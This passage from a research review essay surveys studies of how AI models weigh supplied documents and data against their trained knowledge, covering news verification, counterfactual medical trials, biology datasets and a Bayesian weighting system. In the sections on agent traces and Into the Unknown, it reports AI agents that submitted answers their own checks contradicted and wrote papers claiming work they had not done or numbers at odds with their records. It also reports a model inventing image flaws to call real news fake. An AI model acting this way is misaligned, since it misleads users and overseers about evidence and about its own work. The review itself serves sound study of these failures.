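These are single cases, so they don't show how often models reject true reports. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, systematically tested four models on news articles without letting them search. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called true entertainment stories fake more often than true hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news had little consistent effect, so writing style alone doesn't explain the gap.

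A reader who knows that gossip is more often false should demand stronger evidence for it and will then reject more true gossip too, so the higher error rate is not in itself a mistake. But when Lai examined a sample of the wrongly rejected stories, one recurring reason was that the models treated claims about private life as inherently unverifiable, which may justify answering "unknown" but not "fake". Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms with no detectable loss in catching fake stories, although the same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

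### Inventing a deception

Gemini 3 claimed that "dead giveaways" in the images Karpathy offered as evidence proved they were fake. ChatGPT attributed the reports of Maduro's capture to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Such explanations can do more harm than a plain wrong answer because, as Columbia Journalism Review warns, they may persuade users that somebody has manipulated them.

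Fake pictures of an event are not evidence that it didn't happen. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined viral pictures that seemed to show guards escorting him across an airfield. A detection tool found the watermark of Google's image software in some of them, and the fact-checkers concluded that the photographs were fake. They did not conclude that the capture itself was fake, and the White House had confirmed it.

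Their doubt rested on a watermark, which other people could look for and which would have counted just as much against a picture of something unsurprising. Gemini 3 started from the premise that the year was 2024, inferred that the images had to be fake, and then described flaws that would fit this conclusion. If an agent dismisses each new article or image as another forgery, no evidence can change its conclusion, and its prior for the surprising claim is zero in practice.

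Fraud can still be the best explanation for a surprising result, as it was for Soal's experiments, where the alternative was telepathy. In Karpathy's case, the alternative was the ordinary one that a year had passed since the model's training data ended. An agent that suspects deception should compare its probability with that of the claim being true, then look for features that are likely in a forgery but not in a genuine document. Undetected flaws limit how much weight a single source can carry, but this matters less in Karpathy's case because faking reports from several competing news organisations, each with its own staff on the story, is much harder than faking one.

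### Does teaching suspicion lower belief in true claims?

Warning readers about deception could stop them from accepting claims uncritically but make them dismiss claims too confidently instead. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a warning makes people and language models doubt true claims as well as false ones.

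The researchers used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. A briefing based on this "playbook" explained the strategies, how common they are and which tend to occur together. The full version of the briefing added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

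The reminder matters because the 65% is not a likelihood ratio. How much an appeal to authority counts against a claim also depends on how often true claims include such appeals, and true medical advice includes them very often.

The test used 40 true claims and 240 false ones about events after the first model's training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the false claims. Two language models, answering as simulated American adults, and 749 real American adults rated how believable the claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated 20 claims.

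| Who judged | Change in briefing | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | From none to the full briefing | Rose from 4.03 to 4.69 | Fell from 3.25 to 2.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (claims it reported knowing nothing about) | From none to strategies without the reminder | Fell from 5.26 to 4.82 | Did not fall |
| People | From none to the full briefing | Stayed at about 5.1 | Fell by 0.23 |

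Teaching a model suspicion can backfire, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the briefing left out the reminder, the model's ratings separated true claims from false ones by only 0.44 points, half the gap with no briefing. With the reminder, the gap was 1.96 points. GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem, but it too did best with the full briefing.

In people, neither version of the briefing lowered belief in true claims, but the benefit was small. The gap in belief between true and false claims grew by 0.23 points on average, which was not statistically significant. It grew by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar subjects (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and hardly at all for familiar ones. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced their ratings. Fewer people finished the study when their briefing covered the strategies (85%, compared with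 92%), so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

A language model generated all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may therefore have helped partly by drawing attention to how a language model writes falsehoods, and Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI-generated misinformation. The models also had little stored knowledge of the events in the true claims. A true claim that contradicts what a model learned in training, as the date did for Gemini 3, would be a harder test of whether suspicion makes models reject true claims.

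## What do AI systems do when supplied evidence contradicts what they know?

Gemini 3 rejected genuine news articles that contradicted its training, but one incident can't show how often models do this or how often they make the opposite mistake of accepting false evidence. To measure both, researchers create knowledge conflicts with altered documents or datasets and count how often a model chooses each answer.

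Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, summarise the earlier tests. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages to expose conflicts between the text and what a model had learned. In 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models were highly receptive to evidence that contradicted their knowledge when that evidence was coherent. ClashEval (2024) measured whether false documents overrode correct answers and whether accurate documents corrected wrong ones. FaithEval (2025) rewarded models for following a passage even when it contradicted common knowledge, so the same response can fail one test and pass another.

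Newer studies have extended the method to medical trials and data analysis, which are closer to what a research agent does.

### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) started from 203 clinical questions that Cochrane reviewers had answered from randomised trials. Each question asks whether some outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the trial reports needed to answer it. A language model then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports but left the numbers unchanged. The new name was a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered questions.

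The team tested nine models, all well behind today's best: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, and HuatuoGPT-o1, which has extra medical training.

Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain". With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, so if the original trials had found that a drug helped, the models generally answered that the bowling ball did too. A search of 1,600 sampled answers found no refusals. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither medical training nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference.

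One version of the prompt told the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. This made them more doubtful about both fake and real treatments. The better measure is how much more often they chose "uncertain" for a fake treatment than for the real one, and under this prompt that difference averaged less than 13 percentage points for every model.

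The models treated nonsense words and poisons similarly, which is the clearest sign that they gave plausibility little weight. "Blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, so it is reasonable to believe a good trial of it. The prior probability that mustard gas is a medicine is so low that the claim would remain very improbable even after the same trial. An agent that weighed plausibility would answer the two questions very differently.

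Mo and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of doubt. Its labels matched human ones in 90% of 70 checked cases. Once the reports were present, up to 80% of the answers about poisons showed no awareness that anything was wrong. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

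A smaller experiment tracked how Qwen2.5 represented the word "toaster" as it processed the altered reports. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from treatments using the model's internal representations of the words. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled "toaster" a treatment. Inserting the word into random sentences from trial reports did not have this effect. Mo and colleagues interpret the change as context overwriting the model's knowledge of toasters. But a person who learned that "Toaster" was a trial's code name for a drug would also start to think of it as a treatment, without forgetting what a toaster is. The experiment, which covers one word in one model, can't distinguish between these possibilities.

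### A prompt to check the passage

In FutureBench, Lai and Huang used 3,629 questions about news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, which the models could have learned about in training. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages in the style of a news report. One supported the correct answer, one supported a particular false answer, and one left the question unanswered. Each model also answered without a passage, which showed what it already knew.

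The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. A second prompt, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage or abstain. The table shows the results for the older events.

| Model | False answers adopted, baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Correct with a true passage, baseline | Correct with a true passage, Verify |
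|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 77% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 86% | 64% |

Verify made every model worse on both measures. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden had chosen as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline prompt, despite a passage naming Julian Castro. Under Verify, it answered Castro. Across the older events, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on 6. It had answered 707 of those 976 questions correctly under the baseline prompt.

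This is partly because Verify checked whether the passage contained enough evidence, was relevant and was consistent with itself, and a well-written falsehood passes all three tests. The prompt did let the model use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions, but a model that detected the falsehood was supposed to abstain and had no way to answer from memory instead.

With true passages, most of the lost answers were abstentions. GPT-5.1 abstained in 536 of the 550 cases where it lost a correct answer. Sometimes both errors occurred on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini repeated the false passage's answer but abstained when given the true passage. Verify therefore made the models worse at telling true passages from false ones, rather than simply more or less likely to accept passages in general.

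The Verify prompt combines a check with a rule about which source takes priority. To separate the two, Lai and Huang tested two more prompts on 902 of the newer questions. One gave the passage priority without asking for a check. The other asked the model to weigh both sources and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seemed wrong.

| Prompt | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
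|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| Passage has priority, no check | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Verify | 95.6% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 79.2% | 92.2% |
| Weigh both, prefer own knowledge | 69.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.6% |

The percentages are the shares of false answers that the models adopted. In all five models, giving the passage priority raised adoption, and switching from that prompt to Verify lowered it. This suggests that the priority rule causes the harm and the check slightly reduces it. For o4-mini, the rule added 15 points and the check removed fewer than 2.

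The evidence for this split is weaker than it looks in the table. The prompts differ in wording as well as in these two features, and Verify also makes it easier to abstain. The comparison doesn't directly explain the jump from 34% to 87% on older questions, because it used only newer events, and no model could answer more than 10% of the full set of newer questions without a passage. A shorter checking prompt told o4-mini to fall back on its own knowledge if the passage seemed unreliable, but adoption still rose from 82% to 90%. If a false passage can pass the check, checking may itself make the model more likely to accept it.

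The prompt that corrected most of the errors told models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. With this prompt, each model recovered between 82% and 99% of the correct answers on older events that Verify had replaced with false ones. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of 552. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline.

This success doesn't make the prompt safe for general use. Telling a model to trust its stored knowledge is wrong when that knowledge is out of date, as it was for Gemini 3. Lai and Huang grouped questions that a model answered wrongly with those where it abstained, so their results don't show how the prompt affects a model that is confidently wrong. On the 902 newer questions, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the false answers under this prompt, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

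The passages also had no named source, so the models could judge them only by their content. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of Gemini's grades in a sample of 200, but no human checked them.

### Biology data with the evidence removed or reversed

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents that have to work out answers from data, using 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Each question could be answered by calculating a simple statistic from the study's data, such as which gene is most active in a certain cell type.

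The researchers then edited the data. In one version, they shuffled the cells and changed their labels without affecting the answer. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the relevant gene. In a third, they reversed the evidence so that the same statistic supported a different option. They recalculated the statistic on every version to make sure each edit had worked.

In one question, the agent has to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, Opus still answered PECAM1.

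Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of answers that respond properly to such edits. An answer counts only if the agent is right with the original data, follows the evidence when it is reversed, and reacts when it is removed, either by changing its answer or by reporting that the data are insufficient to decide.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
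|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The first three agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data, 83% without it and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Haiku, the weakest model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it sometimes changed its answer when the evidence was removed but didn't report that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report of the missing evidence, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. The estimates are rough because there were only 18 questions. The 95% confidence interval for how often Opus followed reversed data, for example, runs from 39% to 80%.

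An agent given reversed data may be weighing the prior sensibly if it reports the conflict and keeps the textbook answer. In one reversed dataset, the gene for rhodopsin was most active in the eye's cone cells, although biologists have long known that rod cells make rhodopsin. Sonnet concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. A mislabelled column is far more likely than rods without rhodopsin, and Sonnet was right that someone had tampered with the data.

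But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that were biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. No textbook fact makes any particular proportion nearly impossible, so prior knowledge gives agents much less reason to ignore the data in those cases.

Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was competing with the data by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The evidence stayed the same, but an agent could no longer recognise genes such as PECAM1. For the three Claude models, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could still do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to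 69%.

### How the April 2026 study coded ignored evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents handle evidence they gather themselves. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, including identifying dissolved metals and working out a molecule's structure. They found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, the step-by-step records of their runs.

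That percentage comes from a much smaller sample, apparently 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. A trace counted as ignoring evidence if the agent collected any evidence that it never used. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with about 96% of the labels and arrows.

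So the 68% includes any trace with at least one piece of unused evidence, even if the rest was used. The scheme also required the labeller to mark every tool output as evidence, so a routine message confirming that a file had been saved could count as ignored evidence. This may be why the rate was higher in tasks that mainly required following a procedure (82%) than in those that required testing hypotheses (60%).

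The differences between models support the same conclusion. The rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, though the exact figures are uncertain because a passage in the paper's appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o. Claude performed best on the tasks and also tended to make the most tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a worse scientist.

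Another of the study's measures is closer to a knowledge conflict. In 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised the hypothesis nor considered an alternative. In one case, Claude simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" and then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer. These rates are much lower than 68%, but such errors are more serious than failing to use a file listing.

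The study also found that agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of traces. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise.

In a separate experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents most of the steps from an earlier failed run and let them continue. Success fell to 12% or less in the tasks of identifying metals and molecules. The agents mostly carried on from the faulty reasoning instead of starting again. This is another case of agents accepting what they are given, though it differs somewhat from believing a document because the inserted steps looked like the agent's own earlier work.

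All three models are now old. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine newer agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, though it was also the automated judge. The study shows that even recent agents often write conclusions their evidence doesn't support, although it didn't test conflicts with stored knowledge.

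### Why accept a report but keep a remembered gene?

It seems odd that models accept the results of a trial of bowling balls but don't revise what they say about a gene when a dataset contradicts it. Differences between the models may be part of the explanation, since no model was tested on both MedCounterFact and the biology test.

The contrast between how models treat text and data is also smaller than it looks. Under FutureBench's baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on only 33% of the older questions it could answer unaided, and o4-mini did so on 22%. The Claude agents in the biology test followed reversed data 61% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but these figures aren't evidence that models generally trust text and distrust data.

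The strength of the prior affects how models respond to contradicting evidence. The best evidence for this is the experiment with coded gene names, because it removed the prior but left the measurements unchanged. Coding the names also removed other clues to meaning, so competition from prior knowledge may not fully explain the result. FutureBench fits the same pattern. Under the baseline prompt, all five models adopted fewer false answers on older questions whose answers they knew than on ones whose answers they didn't.

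One of Zhang and Li's comparisons is weak evidence against the idea that strong priors keep agents from following contradictory data. Agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they could answer the question without data and in 57% of runs where they couldn't. If strong priors were the obstacle, the second figure should be higher. The evidence is weak because only three questions were hard to answer without data. Agents followed every reversal on two of them and none on the third, for which the data allowed another reasonable analysis.

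MedCounterFact is a bigger problem for this explanation because models accepted both mustard gas and an unknown word as medicines, despite having a much stronger prior against mustard gas. A strong prior therefore isn't enough to make a model resist a report. Something in the task also has to prompt the model to use that prior.

Instructions are one possible explanation. They affected the results in FutureBench, where the same models gave different answers to the same questions and passages when only the prompt changed. It is less certain which part of the prompt caused the difference.

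The wording of the questions may have a similar effect, though none of these studies tested it. MedCounterFact's questions begin with phrases such as "Given these studies", which direct the model to the reports. The hamstring tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells. Read literally, it concerns what the original researchers did, which deleting a gene from the file doesn't change. Each model may have been answering the question as written. With coded gene names, the agent could no longer answer from memory and had to use the data.

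The answer format explains part of the agents' behavior when evidence was missing. In the original biology test, agents had to choose one of the listed options. They reported that the data were insufficient to choose an answer in 35% of the runs with evidence removed, but gave the original answer anyway in 84% of those cases. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with evidence removed and never with intact data. The benchmark's credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%.

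The same option helped much less with reversed data, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%. That makes sense, because reversed data do support an answer. The format doesn't explain the MedCounterFact results either. The models tested could always choose "uncertain", and they accepted the fake treatments even when they could give free-form answers.

Another possible explanation is that a report states its conclusion, while a dataset leaves the agent to draw one. An agent that finds an unexpected number in a dataset can blame a faulty label or its own analysis, but it has less room to do so when it reads a sentence reporting fewer deaths. This explanation fits the rhodopsin case but remains a conjecture. Testing it would require giving the same model the same surprising result twice, once as a data file and once as a written finding.

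### When following implausible evidence is right

Some tasks only require an agent to report what the documents contain. A user may want a summary of a homeopathy trial or a list of its reported outcomes, and an agent that replaced the reported result with its own opinion would do the job badly. FaithEval's scoring suits this kind of task. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the documents they receive, and they don't claim to know exactly where the exceptions should begin. "Fewer deaths with mustard gas" is the correct answer for someone who asks what the altered trials found, but a dangerous one for someone who asks whether to take mustard gas. MedCounterFact's questions fall between these two, so its results are clearer evidence that the models rarely warned readers than that the models held false beliefs.

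Following a document can also be right when the question is about the world. Suppose a model remembers the right answer to a certain kind of question 90% of the time, and a certain kind of document is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that the document is right and the memory wrong is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. The probability of the reverse is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. When the two disagree, the odds are therefore about 2 to 1 in favour of the document, even though the model's memory is usually right.

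If only half the documents are right, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of memory. Lai and Huang supplied a false passage for every true one, so their test resembles this second case. Their repairing prompt suits a collection with that many false documents, but it could do harm when the source is a well-edited reference work. The same reasoning makes the high adoption rates on newer events less alarming. When a model has no prior information about an event, it is reasonable for it to accept a single coherent news report, unless it has been told that many of the reports are false.

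## How can an AI system be built to weigh the two?

Whether an agent should trust a document over its own memory depends on how often such documents are right. An agent built to respond the same way to every disagreement will therefore be wrong in some settings. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) work out what information a system needs to avoid this, and then build such a system.

### The odds that the document is right

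For knowledge conflicts, Pham and Tran write Bayes' theorem in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

**log (odds that the document is right and not memory) = log (ρc / ρm) + log (likelihood ratio)**

Here ρc is the share of conflicts in which the document is right, and ρm is the share in which memory is right. Their ratio is the prior odds, which depend on where the agent gets its documents, since a medical reference library and an open web search provide different shares of reliable ones. The likelihood ratio accounts for any other evidence about which of the two is right.

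If documents are right 95% of the time and memory 90%, as in the earlier example, the prior odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the document when the two disagree. Suppose the model gives the same answer from memory six times out of six, and this happens four times as often when memory is right as when the document is right. The odds are then about 2 to 1 in favour of memory, so the agent should use the answer from memory.

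In this analysis, a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and an abstention scores zero. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the best answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

Most existing methods apply a fixed rule, like the FutureBench prompts that gave one source priority. Suppose the model's memory is right 70% of the time, both when the document is right and when it is wrong, and the two never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the expected score per 100 questions.

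| Share of documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always trust memory | Answer only if they agree | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50 | 40 | 17.5 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 70% | 40 | 40 | 49 | 49 |
| 90% | 80 | 40 | 63 | 80 |

Each rule has one average score on right documents and another on wrong ones, so its overall score changes in a straight line with the share of documents that are right. An agent that knows this share can trust memory up to about 57%, answer only on agreement from there to about 77%, and follow the document above that. It then matches the best of the three rules at every share, and its score follows a curve that bends upwards. Pham and Tran prove that the same holds for any fixed rules, provided that settings differ only in how often the documents are right.

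### Why the size of a disagreement does not show who is right

A system could react to each disagreement as it arises instead of asking for the mix. An earlier method, AdaCAD, compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the document. The more the two predictions differ, the harder it pushes the answer towards the document. But its measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has the same value if the two predictions are swapped. AdaCAD can therefore push equally hard towards the document whether the document or the model's memory is wrong.

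Pham and Tran tested this with GRACE, a benchmark they built from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Each question comes with four versions of the relevant facts:

- the original facts
- the facts with a necessary one missing
- the facts with a wrong one in its place
- the facts with both the right and the wrong one

The question and the model's unaided answer stay the same, so only the supplied facts can change the score.

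When Llama 3.1 8B was given wrong facts, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly unaided and 0.367 if it couldn't, a difference well within chance. In 267 cases where the model could answer correctly unaided but was given wrong facts, it answered wrongly 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% of the time with AdaCAD. AdaCAD also scored higher than any other method when the facts were right. It is in effect another fixed rule in favour of documents, and its effect is strongest when they contradict the model most.

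### Notes, a two-part answer and the option to abstain

Pham and Tran's own system collects evidence about the model's memory separately and lets the user state how reliable the documents are. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the supplied facts and writes short notes about what it knows, such as a note that contradicts one of the facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
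2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a matching phrase, such as "I believe" or "I am not sure".
3. The model gives a two-part answer, with one part for what the supplied facts imply and the other for what it knows.
4. A trained classifier gives each candidate answer a probability. The system adjusts the probabilities of document-based answers for the share of right documents that the user states, then picks the most probable answer or abstains if none exceeds 50%.

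The last step uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to adjust the probability. The classifier learned from data in which a quarter of the documents were right, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user states 75%, the odds are 3 to 1, nine times as high. A document-based answer with a probability of 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which the adjustment raises to 6 to 1, or 86%. If the user states 10%, the same answer falls to 18% and the system won't choose it.

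Scores on GRACE are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5 35B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. Most of the gain came from cases in which the supplied facts weren't simply right. When the facts were wrong, the system scored 17.9 with Qwen, while an ordinary prompt scored −63.9. When Pham and Tran varied the share of right documents and told the system the true share, its lead over the best existing method with Qwen was about 26 points at 25% and 21 points at 50%. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%.

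These are favourable conditions, because the classifier was trained on GRACE questions and the user knew the true share. Some of the wrong facts were also absurd. George Washington was the default wrong answer, so one set of facts apparently described him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. But removing all such cases barely changed the scores.

The system did much worse on other tests. Pham and Tran fixed their predictions in advance and ran it on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an alteration. With Llama, it beat two rival methods by 12 and 26 points but still scored −29.1, when abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The classifier gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The system also needs a model that knows the subject well enough to check the document. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen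 was wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

The stated share is a base rate for documents rather than a prior for a claim, so a trial of a new anti-inflammatory drug and a trial of a 30C homeopathic remedy could get the same share if they came from the same journal. Only the model's notes could distinguish them, for example by stating that a 30C pill contains none of the original substance. GRACE's questions are about recorded facts, so it doesn't show whether the notes would help with an untested remedy.

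### A key that stops working

Training might also teach a model when to stop relying on its prior knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the balance between a prior and new evidence, using a puzzle for which they could calculate the right answer exactly.

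The player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. For 5% of chests, the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same in both cases.

The odds that the rule has changed start at 1 to 19. The key always fails if the rule has changed and fails 20% of the time if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds by 5. After one, two and three failures, the odds are 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19, so the probability rises from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87%. If *p* is the probability that the rule has changed, the hammer works on the next attempt with probability *p* and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − *p*). The hammer is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player with one attempt left uses it after two failures but not after one.

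Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. When the scripted player in these games estimated a 57% chance that the rule had changed, it chose the hammer 57% of the time, although choosing it every time would have won more games. The models copied this closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

Reinforcement learning made the models hedge less. They now chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. For chests whose rule changed 30% of the time, one failure is enough reason to switch, and the models' use of the hammer after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. The training therefore didn't make them stick with the key when they had enough reason to switch, even though the key had earned most of the rewards.

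But their choices no longer matched the probabilities. A research agent has to report how likely a claim is as well as act on it. If rewards for good decisions distort its stated confidence in the same way, its decisions may improve while its reports become less accurate.

The training failed when the right choice was rare. In another set of games, most players kept using the key until it had failed four times. When players switched to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 models trained with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When players switched in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs produced a model that did. In those runs, reinforcement learning cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

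The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reward, so a model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses the hammer at the right moment and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate before training how many such groups to expect. With about 35, a run had an even chance of learning the switch, and with about 80, it had a 90% chance. When they trained the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, almost exactly as many as the calculation predicted.

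Accepting a surprising but well-supported result could be a rare action of this kind for a research agent. If its training tasks nearly always reward the conventional answer, it may not accept such results often enough to learn when that is right. Developers could include more tasks in which an implausible claim turns out to be true. This extrapolates from tiny models, with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, that played an artificial game in a 108-word language, and the figure of 35 applies only to that game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough to repeat the experiment.

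### How many observations a belief is worth

An agent that has read many studies needs to remember how much evidence it has seen as well as what the evidence suggested. Suppose two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both would put the chance of another head at 50%, but if the next toss is heads, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

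In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly language models hold such beliefs. They showed a model 64 coin tosses, either as a list of every outcome or as total counts of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and compared how much the old and new tosses influenced the model. If the old tosses had four times the influence of the new ones, the model was treating them as worth 64 observations, which is correct for both formats.

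Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary was worth 9 to 151. The table shows four of the larger models. One question asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, so their correct answers are equivalent.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
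|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These errors could make a research agent give new evidence too much weight or too little. Suppose its notes record that 32 of 64 patients improved, and it then reads results for 16 more. The new patients should get 20% of the weight in its estimate. If the agent treats the notes as worth 9 patients, the new patients get 64%, and if it treats the notes as worth 151, they get about 10%. Because the error varies in direction, a developer can't correct it with a fixed adjustment.

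Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the weight of the evidence afresh each time they reread the text, rather than keeping a count. The results when models wrote the numbers down support this explanation. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written total even when the model had miscounted.

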